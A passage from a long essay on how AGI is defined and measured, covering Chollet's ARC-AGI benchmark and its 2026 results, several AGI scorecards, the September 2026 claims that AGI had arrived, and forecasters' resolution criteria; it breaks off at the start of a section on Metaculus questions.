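For example, suppose the practice examples label −0.75 "no" and 0.15 "yes". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are "yes". If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "yes", that rule fails, and the learner needed more than the simplest rule that fit its practice examples.

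Each task contributes the following amount, which Chollet then weights and averages over the scope:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long, and two learners both reach a skill of 0.9. Learner A starts with 200 of those bits and picks up the other 800 the first time it sees the practice games. Learner B's programmers supplied 600 bits. Its practice games contain the other 400, but B absorbs them only on the sixth viewing. The formula counts relevant information each time the learner sees it, until the learner absorbs it, so B's experience is 6 × 400 = 2,400 bits. B's generalisation difficulty is lower because its programmers supplied more of what the practice games leave out.

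| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Contribution | 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.2 / 3.0 = 0.06 |

An ordinary test would rate the learners as equal, but on Chollet's formula A scores 7.5 times as high as B.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate real ones exactly, because the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as universal intelligence does. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet accepts that this choice is subjective and does not claim to have found the one true definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but agrees that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems right, since a doctor who learns slowly but diagnoses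 brilliantly would do badly on the formula, and most people would still call that doctor intelligent.

### Why the test starts from human knowledge

Chollet agrees with LeCun that human abilities are specialised. People can quickly find a route close to the shortest one through a few points on a map, a task that resembles everyday navigation. But when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They handle shape puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet therefore considers human intelligence general only in a limited sense, though he finds it remarkable that people can play the piano and solve equations, which played no part in their evolution.

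Chollet still bases his test on people, because any test needs a scope and he thinks human tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place every agent on a single absolute scale.

A fair comparison also requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge. Chollet uses a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which describes what humans seem to know from birth. Infants expect objects to hold together and not to vanish, and they expect agents to pursue goals. They can compare small numbers and have a basic sense of distance, inside and outside. The puzzles are allowed to rely on these ideas but not on language, the meaning of arrows or knowledge of cats and dogs. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled exactly which knowledge is innate.

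### A puzzle from the first version

Mitchell's *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the format of ARC tasks. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after some change, and has to make the same change to a new grid.

In one of the public puzzles, each "before" grid has three rows of three squares and each "after" grid has nine rows of nine. One could solve it like this:

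1. The "after" grid is three times as wide and three times as tall, so it divides into nine blocks, each the size of the "before" grid.
2. Every block is either entirely black or an exact copy of the "before" grid.
3. The copies appear wherever the "before" grid has a coloured square. If its top-left square is coloured, for example, the top-left block is a copy.
4. This rule fits all the examples, so it should also work on the new grid.

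Here is the new grid and its solution, with # for orange and a dot for black:

```
# . #        # . #  . . .  # . #
# . #        # . #  . . .  # . #
# # .        # # .  . . .  # # .
```

             # . #  . . .  # . #
             # . #  . . .  # . #
             # # .  . . .  # # .

             # . #  # . #  . . .
             # . #  # . #  . . .
             # # .  # # .  . . .
```

The solver has to get all 81 squares right. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that the "skill" a solver acquires is a single rule, inferred from a few examples, so the test does not measure learning over weeks or months.

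### The three versions

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand for the first version and kept some of them secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, and together they solved every one. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about a fifth. ARC Prize (2024), which Chollet co-founded to run later contests, reported that the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during that year's contest. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, reached 87.5 per cent at very high cost.

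The second version, from March 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that were harder to solve by trying many possible rules. Many required combining several rules. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the test is based on this criterion. It does not mean that a typical person would solve every puzzle, since one that eight people out of ten failed could still qualify. In December 2025, a system built on GPT-5.2 scored 75 per cent on the public puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) called this well beyond human level, although it was 25 points below the human score that ARC Prize uses.

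The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on both success and the number of actions taken.

| Version | People | Machines near launch | Best later result |
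|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | 97% and 98% for two testers | about 20% | 87.5% by the end of 2024, and higher since |
| 2 (2025) | at least two people solved each puzzle | under 5% | 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
| 3 (2026) | people could solve every game | under 1% | 100% with saved reasoning, 81.2% without |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen achieved the winning score on the second version. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03 per cent. Contest programs must run without internet access on limited hardware, so a large company's most powerful model cannot enter. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another successful entry, which scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. In this entry, several copies of a freely available language model write and test small programs that transform the grids, and a further step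 inspects and revises their answers.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The third version at first looked much harder for machines. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's model and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's. About four months later, on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, with best scores of 62.7 per cent in one and 99.9 per cent in the other.

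The difference came from the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model. A harness determines which tools the model can use and what information it keeps between requests. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it had written. With the second harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning, and the software condensed long conversations to save space.

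ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but usually mattered a great deal with the standard harness, perhaps because Astra then had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes.

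OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with the two memory features on, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The adapter is probably fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember why they made their last move. It provides general memory but no guidance on the games, so Astra still had to work out the rules.

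Some harnesses provide more help. ARC Prize describes a contest entry by Tufa Labs, called The Duck, that converts each game into Python variables so that the model can treat it as a coding problem. In Chollet's terms, the developers have supplied some of the priors. A score from such a system reflects both the model and its harness.

Later models have done better still. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 per cent with the standard harness, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with an adapter and 49.8 per cent with the standard harness.

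### Astra's efficiency compared with people's

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed the level, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. Astra, at maximum effort and with the adapter, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had predicted that machines would still need more actions than people even after they could solve the games, and it acknowledged that Astra had proved this wrong.

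The number of actions is a reasonable measure of experience within a game, but it does not measure priors, which Chollet's formula also includes. A language model has learned from far more text than any person could read, and Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. However, his formula penalises only knowledge relevant to the task, and many of the human testers had presumably played video games before.

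Results on the second version suggest that a system can solve some of the puzzles without much general knowledge. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33 per cent on public puzzles, using pattern-matchers they designed around Core Knowledge. Both scores are far below the winning 91.25 per cent, though differences in design and computing power may explain much of the gap.

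Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. Astra's run at maximum effort with the adapter cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,300 human attempts.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

When ARC Prize launched the third version, it said that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and in September it repeated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, but much of what people learn to do has neither. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive but not proof, and thought the key question was how robustly Astra could model unfamiliar situations. Results on Epoch AI's office tasks suggest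 this caution was justified, since GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard for an employee.

ARC Prize plans to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and to replace them as machines improve. It announced this plan in advance and did not promise that any one version would settle the matter, so a new version does not move the goalposts. Astra's success still counts as evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly.

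However, the plan affects what low scores mean. If a teacher wrote every exam using only questions that one pupil could not answer, that pupil would start near zero each time, however much she had learned in between. Similarly, the scores below 1 per cent in early 2026 showed that the designers had found a weakness in the models, but did not measure how capable the models were overall. The designers also leave out tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, so the series cannot show where machines are ahead.

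It is also unclear when the series should end. In principle, AGI arrives when nobody can find another skill that people learn more efficiently than machines. But designers might fail to find one only because they haven't looked hard enough. ARC Prize could make this condition testable by announcing how long designers will search, what resources they will have and what share of ordinary people must be able to do the tasks.

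People are the reference point for ARC-AGI's priors, choice of tasks and number of actions, and for ARC Prize's definition of AGI. The test is therefore circular in the same way as *A Definition of AGI*, and cannot show whether human intelligence is itself general. But the comparison between the number of actions a system needs to learn an unfamiliar game and the number needed by a typical person who completes it is well defined, whether or not it counts as a measure of general intelligence.

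ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. Most people seldom produce an original idea on demand, so these tasks may be hard for people too. If most people fail them, ARC Prize will have abandoned its plan of using tasks that people find easy, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be fair.

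## AGI scorecards and the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

ARC-AGI tests how well a system learns unfamiliar puzzles and games, and a machine could master it even if it forgot every conversation overnight. AGI scorecards are meant to cover everything that general intelligence might include. Each scorecard lists many tasks or abilities, compares a machine with people on each, and either combines the results or shows them side by side. Three scorecards were available in September 2026, when two executives announced that AGI had arrived, but neither executive used one.

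### Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed the first of these scorecards. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

- A definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, so AGI need not be conscious or think like a person.
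- It should cover both generality and performance.
- It should require mental tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones.
- A system qualifies if it could do the work, even if nobody has put it to use.
- Test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life.
- The definition should describe stages along the way and not just a finishing line.

The result is a grid with five levels of performance. A further level, zero, is for tools without AI, such as calculators.

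| Level of performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | grammar checkers | none |
| 4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
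| 5. Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold | none |

Some disputes about AGI are about which row of the grid deserves the name. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition behind that claim in the "Emerging" row. They match "Competent AGI" with most other definitions, and "Virtuoso AGI" with OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most valuable work.

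In Morris and colleagues' grid, a general system earns a level by reaching it on "most" mental tasks. If testers used 100 tasks, a system could match the median skilled adult on 60, fail the other 40 completely and still count as Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which they did not supply. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the grid has only two columns, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

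A Competent AGI could need more breadth than any individual has, because it is compared with adults who are skilled at each task. On a test of English writing, for example, a machine is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in English. A nurse judged in the same way would be compared with lawyers at drafting contracts, programmers at writing code and Portuguese speakers at translating Portuguese. Unless the list consisted mainly of everyday tasks, the nurse would fall short of "Competent" on most of it.

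### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, gives AI systems a single score. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, weights each at 10 per cent, and sets AGI at 100 per cent. Each ability has its own list of tasks. To test reasoning, for example, an examiner describes a shopper who picks up a can with mouldy crisps inside, and asks whether she is likely to know about the mould. To test long-term memory, the examiner asks about a shopping list or the ending of a draft novel from the day before.

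| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

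GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Developers can hide a gap like this by having the model reread a whole conversation or a large body of code before each answer, so that it seems to remember. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they use a lot of computing power and fail on work that takes weeks.

The paper specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. Anyone can test a system by hand and publish an estimate, but two examiners could arrive at different scores for the same model.

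### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system A scores 90 per cent on all ten abilities, while system B scores 100 per cent on nine and zero on storing long-term memories, so both average 90 per cent. After a month in an office, A would know its colleagues and unfinished projects, but B would have to learn about them again every morning. *A Definition of AGI* gives a similar example, describes the problem as a form of amnesia, and recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

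Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises such gaps. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, the generalised mean is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This reduces GPT-4 from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5 from 58 to 24 per cent. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point above the total in the table.)

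A score of zero causes trouble here, because the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny number, one-millionth of full marks. For systems A and B, the results are:

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean, with zero replaced by one-hundredth | 90% | 63% |
| Geometric mean, with zero replaced by one-millionth | 90% | 25% |
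| Fourati's combined measure | 90% | 38% |
| Lowest score | 90% | 0% |

All the stricter methods rank A above B, as they should. But B's geometric mean falls from 63 to 25 per cent when the substitute for its zero score changes from one very small number to another, a difference in ability that few practical tests could detect. Fourati's measure is useful for detecting an uneven profile, but its exact value means little when one of the scores is zero.

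Fourati supports the measure by comparing its result for GPT-5 with the model's scores on the second version of ARC-AGI, which were about 10 and 18 per cent for two settings. The measure's 24 per cent is closer to those scores than 58 per cent is. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. The best score on the same puzzles has since passed 90 per cent, which does not mean that models have 90 per cent of general intelligence.

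### Whether anyone can justify the weights

Hendrycks and his co-authors chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth" and accept that other weights could be reasonable. The score depends just as much on which abilities are listed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that one standard version of the theory contains sixteen broad abilities, and that *A Definition of AGI* leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Adding those six with the same weight as the others would lower GPT-5's total from 57 to 36 per cent if it scored zero on all of them. That version of the theory also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Merging them in the original list would raise GPT-5's total to 61 per cent.

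If psychologists weighted abilities by how strongly they correlate with g in human test scores, they would give little weight to abilities that nearly everyone shares, because those contribute almost nothing to g. Remembering what happened yesterday is one such ability, yet a machine without it is severely limited.

The weights would be better justified if they predicted how well AI systems do real jobs. Researchers could score many systems on the ten abilities, measure how well the same systems do a range of jobs, and calculate which weights best predict the results. The best weights would differ from job to job, since a translator needs different abilities from an accountant. This method would therefore justify separate weights for each job, but not a single set for intelligence in general.

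A scorecard could also drop weights and require a minimum score on every ability. This would exclude system B, but it might exclude some people too. In 1953 surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy, and he almost completely lost the ability to form new lasting memories. He could still hold a conversation and solve puzzles, and his IQ was above average. He could not live independently, yet few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence. People who demand long-term memory from machines may have adaptability in mind, which Molaison had largely lost even though he kept a broad range of existing skills.

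### Profiles instead of totals

Google DeepMind's second scorecard, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generating outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

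Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, using questions it has not seen. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of them the system beats on each faculty. The resulting profile shows weaknesses as clearly as strengths, so no one has to decide how much skill in mathematics makes up for a lack of memory.

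Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, but that one that lags behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This standard is much harder to meet than it sounds. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. In reality, the scores are positively correlated. Suppose each score is the sum of a part shared by all ten and a separate part that varies just as much, so that any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. A person is then above the median on all ten only if the negative of the shared part is smaller than every separate part. These eleven numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and one person in eleven would meet the standard.

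About 91 per cent of people would therefore be below the median on at least one faculty, yet nobody denies that they have general intelligence. Only an unusually well-rounded person would meet the standard. A fairer minimum would be the level that, say, 95 per cent of people reach on each faculty, because a score below that would be a real gap by human standards.

Nobody can yet apply the scorecard in full. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary systems, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition do not exist. They also have no evidence about how a weakness in one faculty affects real work. Tools complicate testing too, because a history test measures search skills rather than memory if the system can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human participants the same tools.

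### The argument in *Nature*

If most people have weaknesses, a machine should not need a perfect profile to count as generally intelligent. In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, made a similar argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* and concluded that AI does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They assumed that humans have general intelligence, and added that it comes in degrees. They set aside the view that nobody has it, which they considered coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI.

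Much of the comment is evidence of what language models can do, and Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces part of it. In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and decide which is which. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Models had also achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems, and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed. Chen and colleagues concluded that anyone who compares fairly and avoids a bias towards humans should accept that, "by reasonable standards", such systems are generally intelligent (Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the passage).

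The list is strong evidence of breadth, because the same kind of system succeeded at very different tasks. The Turing test adds the least. Morris and colleagues had already dismissed it because it often shows how easily people are fooled, and a judge who picks the machine as the human over a real person has clearly not found a reliable sign of humanity. The list also includes only successes. *A Definition of AGI* examined a similar generation of models and gave them a score of zero for storing memories. The two papers hardly disagree about the facts, but *A Definition of AGI* focuses on what a system still lacks rather than on how much it can do.

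Chen and colleagues also criticise sceptics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines can currently do. This criticism does not apply to requirements that predate those successes. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book on AGI described systems that learn to solve problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation", so a critic who asks for lasting learning today is repeating part of an early definition.

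*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that the comment by Chen and colleagues slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and argues that the question itself is the bigger problem. The slip matters because "AGI" has acquired meanings that the older phrase lacks. Someone could agree that a model has general intelligence because of its breadth, yet deny that it is AGI because it cannot do most paid work. Chen and colleagues would need a separate argument to show that such a model is AGI.

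Another objection is that people and language models are not comparable. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon that gave us the concept of intelligence, whereas engineers built the models and know the principle by which they predict text. This is a good reason not to assume that both succeed in the same way, but it does not show that the models are not intelligent, since knowing how engineers built a machine does not settle what it can do.

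### The claims of September 2026

At the briefing on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that people looking back in a few years might decide that AGI was created around this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Information Age. In a separate interview that the AGI Society quotes, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But when a reporter at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", Siegler reports.

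Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. One could reconcile the two men's remarks by treating Brockman's as a claim about history, as Bauschard (2026) does in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*. Bauschard compares Astra with the first smartphone, which began an era although it lacked most features of later phones. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI". However, a claim about how people will one day see the present is hard to test, because no result available now could refute it.

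Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived. He first did so in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. "AGI for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction, since a system that is intelligent only at certain tasks is narrow. Huang also had a commercial interest, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That interest is a reason to ask for a test that somebody else has chosen, though it does not make the claim false.

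Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such failures would show that Astra's abilities are uneven, but unless they were numerous or serious, they would not show that it lacks general intelligence, because an eight-year-old could also find things that many adults do badly. Walsh doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because it is meant to be general.

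### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, a researchers' organisation, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. They include the Turing Test; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain; and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It noted that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

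Astra's results on ordinary benchmarks were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids, and Astra then put the proof into a form a computer could check. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the Society published its comparison. If a company's best results in mathematics, programming and robot control come from three different models, each model may be narrower than the combined results suggest.

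The comparison includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. A system would have to:

1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
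5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a description in ordinary language;
7. write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar;
9. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

Astra's ARC-AGI results are good evidence that it can do the fourth task, though the games there are simple. OpenAI's account of its work on Navier–Stokes is some evidence for the tenth. The Bun port does not meet the requirement for faultless code, because a different model did the work, had a complete program to copy, and introduced new faults. The three prize-level tasks depend on judges' opinions. A system that failed all three could complete at most seven of the ten tasks, so the rule requires at least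 one piece of work that almost no human could produce. Failing is therefore weak evidence against generality, though passing would be impressive evidence for it.

Marcus mentioned these tasks in his reply to Huang, and the list's history helps show whether he had moved the goalposts. Morris and colleagues describe five tasks that he proposed in 2022. Four of them, about films, novels, long programs and proofs, reappear among the ten. The fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, does not, which makes the newer list easier for machines without bodies. The prize-level tasks make it harder, but Marcus agreed to them well before Astra existed.

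The main definitions and tests give the following results for Astra:

| Definition or test | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI" in the 2023 grid | yes | weaker models already qualified in 2023 |
| Turing test | probably | an earlier GPT model succeeded |
| "Competent AGI" in the 2023 grid | undecided | no agreed list of tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | untested in the paper | it scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
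| Burnell and colleagues' profile | untested | tests for several faculties do not exist |
| ARC Prize's definition | not established | the games cover only some human skills |
| OpenAI's charter | not established | no direct measure of most valuable work |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | not established | evidence for only a few tasks |
| Coffee test | untested | it requires a robot in a real kitchen |

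Later assessments did not fill these gaps. At the end of October, in an article on Astra's two ARC-AGI scores, EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI had published no result for the model on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. Astra's successor fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks in November, but one organisation's work cannot show what AI can do across a whole economy.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) concludes from the conflicting results that AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would have ended if a machine had really crossed the threshold. This does not follow. Biologists know a great deal about viruses but still disagree about whether they are alive, because they disagree about what life requires. Huxiu's evidence about reliability is more persuasive. Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at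 80 per cent. A manager could use those figures to decide which jobs to give it without knowing whether it is AGI.

### An essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested" for concepts that competent people go on arguing about indefinitely. Democracy is a standard example. Two people may know exactly how a country runs its elections, yet disagree about whether it is a democracy because one cares most about voting and the other about equal influence. People use these concepts to praise as well as describe, they can rank a concept's several parts differently, and new cases can change how they apply it. Gallie also required that all sides accept the same original example.

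Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that AGI partly fits this description, so more evidence about machines will not be enough to end the dispute. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper applies five kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human mental tests and efficient learning did not. The economic definition depends on whether AI is replacing workers, and evidence on that was lacking.

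The choice of weights in *A Definition of AGI* is a good example of the kind of dispute Gallie described. Someone who thinks memory should count for more than mathematics is not making a factual mistake, and no experiment on GPT-5 could prove them wrong. Aguilera Briones also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who can revise it, which is sensible advice when the people announcing AGI sell models and chips.

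But the fit is imperfect. Aguilera Briones does not decide whether the rivals share an original example. Humans are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that humans are general at all. Each side in disputes about democracy also insists on keeping the word, whereas LeCun has tried several replacements for AGI and Altman called it irrelevant, so neither seems deeply attached to it. Evidence has also changed some verdicts. The best contest score on the second version of ARC-AGI rose from 24 per cent to above 90 after Aguilera Briones's sources were written, which gave anyone who judges intelligence by efficient learning good reason to think better of the machines.

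### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal. Besides the illusion of agreement, they list five "traps" that the concept makes worse. Vague goals lead to experiments that cannot fail. Choices about values look like technical ones. Researchers pursue what is funded or fashionable. Developers who promise a general tool can postpone deciding what it is for. People outside the field have little say. They recommend pursuing several specific goals instead of one and having a wider range of people choose them.

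The events of September 2026 support part of this argument. Researchers could have described everything they had learned about Astra without the word AGI, and would have lost only publicity. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person, reportedly put a difficult proof into checkable form, and operated a computer with some mistakes. Each of these statements is more informative than "AGI has arrived", and each could turn out to be wrong.

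Specific goals don't suit every purpose, however. A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays can say so exactly, but someone worried about machines that could do nearly any job needs a name for that possibility before anyone can list the jobs. Morris and colleagues defend the concept of AGI partly because it helps people discuss such predictions and risks. The case for abandoning the concept is therefore stronger for laboratories choosing what to build next than for people thinking about the more distant future. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues direct their proposal at research goals, so someone could accept it and still use the word when planning ahead.

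### Vague only close up

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area as a destination for someone driving from New York. The driver does not need to know at the start whether that means San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, because all three are thousands of kilometres away in roughly the same direction. "The Bay Area" is a meaningful destination even though the driver will need an address towards the end of the journey.

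The term "AGI" was more useful to researchers in 2006 than in 2026. When no machine could hold a sensible conversation, none met any definition in the table, and people could use the term without settling the details. By 2026 the same model met some definitions but not others, so anyone who said "AGI" without specifying a definition left out essential information.

The comparison works only if the possible destinations are close together. It fits the rows of the 2023 grid quite well, because a system on its way to "Expert" passes through "Competent". Other definitions may lead in different directions. A system that did most office work from stored knowledge but learned new tasks slowly would come close to OpenAI's definition while remaining far from ARC Prize's. A driver leaving New York can also head west for a long time before choosing between San Francisco and Seattle, but eventually has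 to choose.

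## How forecasters define the AGI they predict

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to 2116, and much of the difference comes from how the question is worded. Forecasters need something more concrete than Brockman's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept", because somebody eventually has to decide whether the forecast came true. They therefore write resolution criteria, the conditions that settle a question.

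The best-known examples are two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one community forecast. One is about when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and the other is about when the first "general" one will.

### The "weakly general" question

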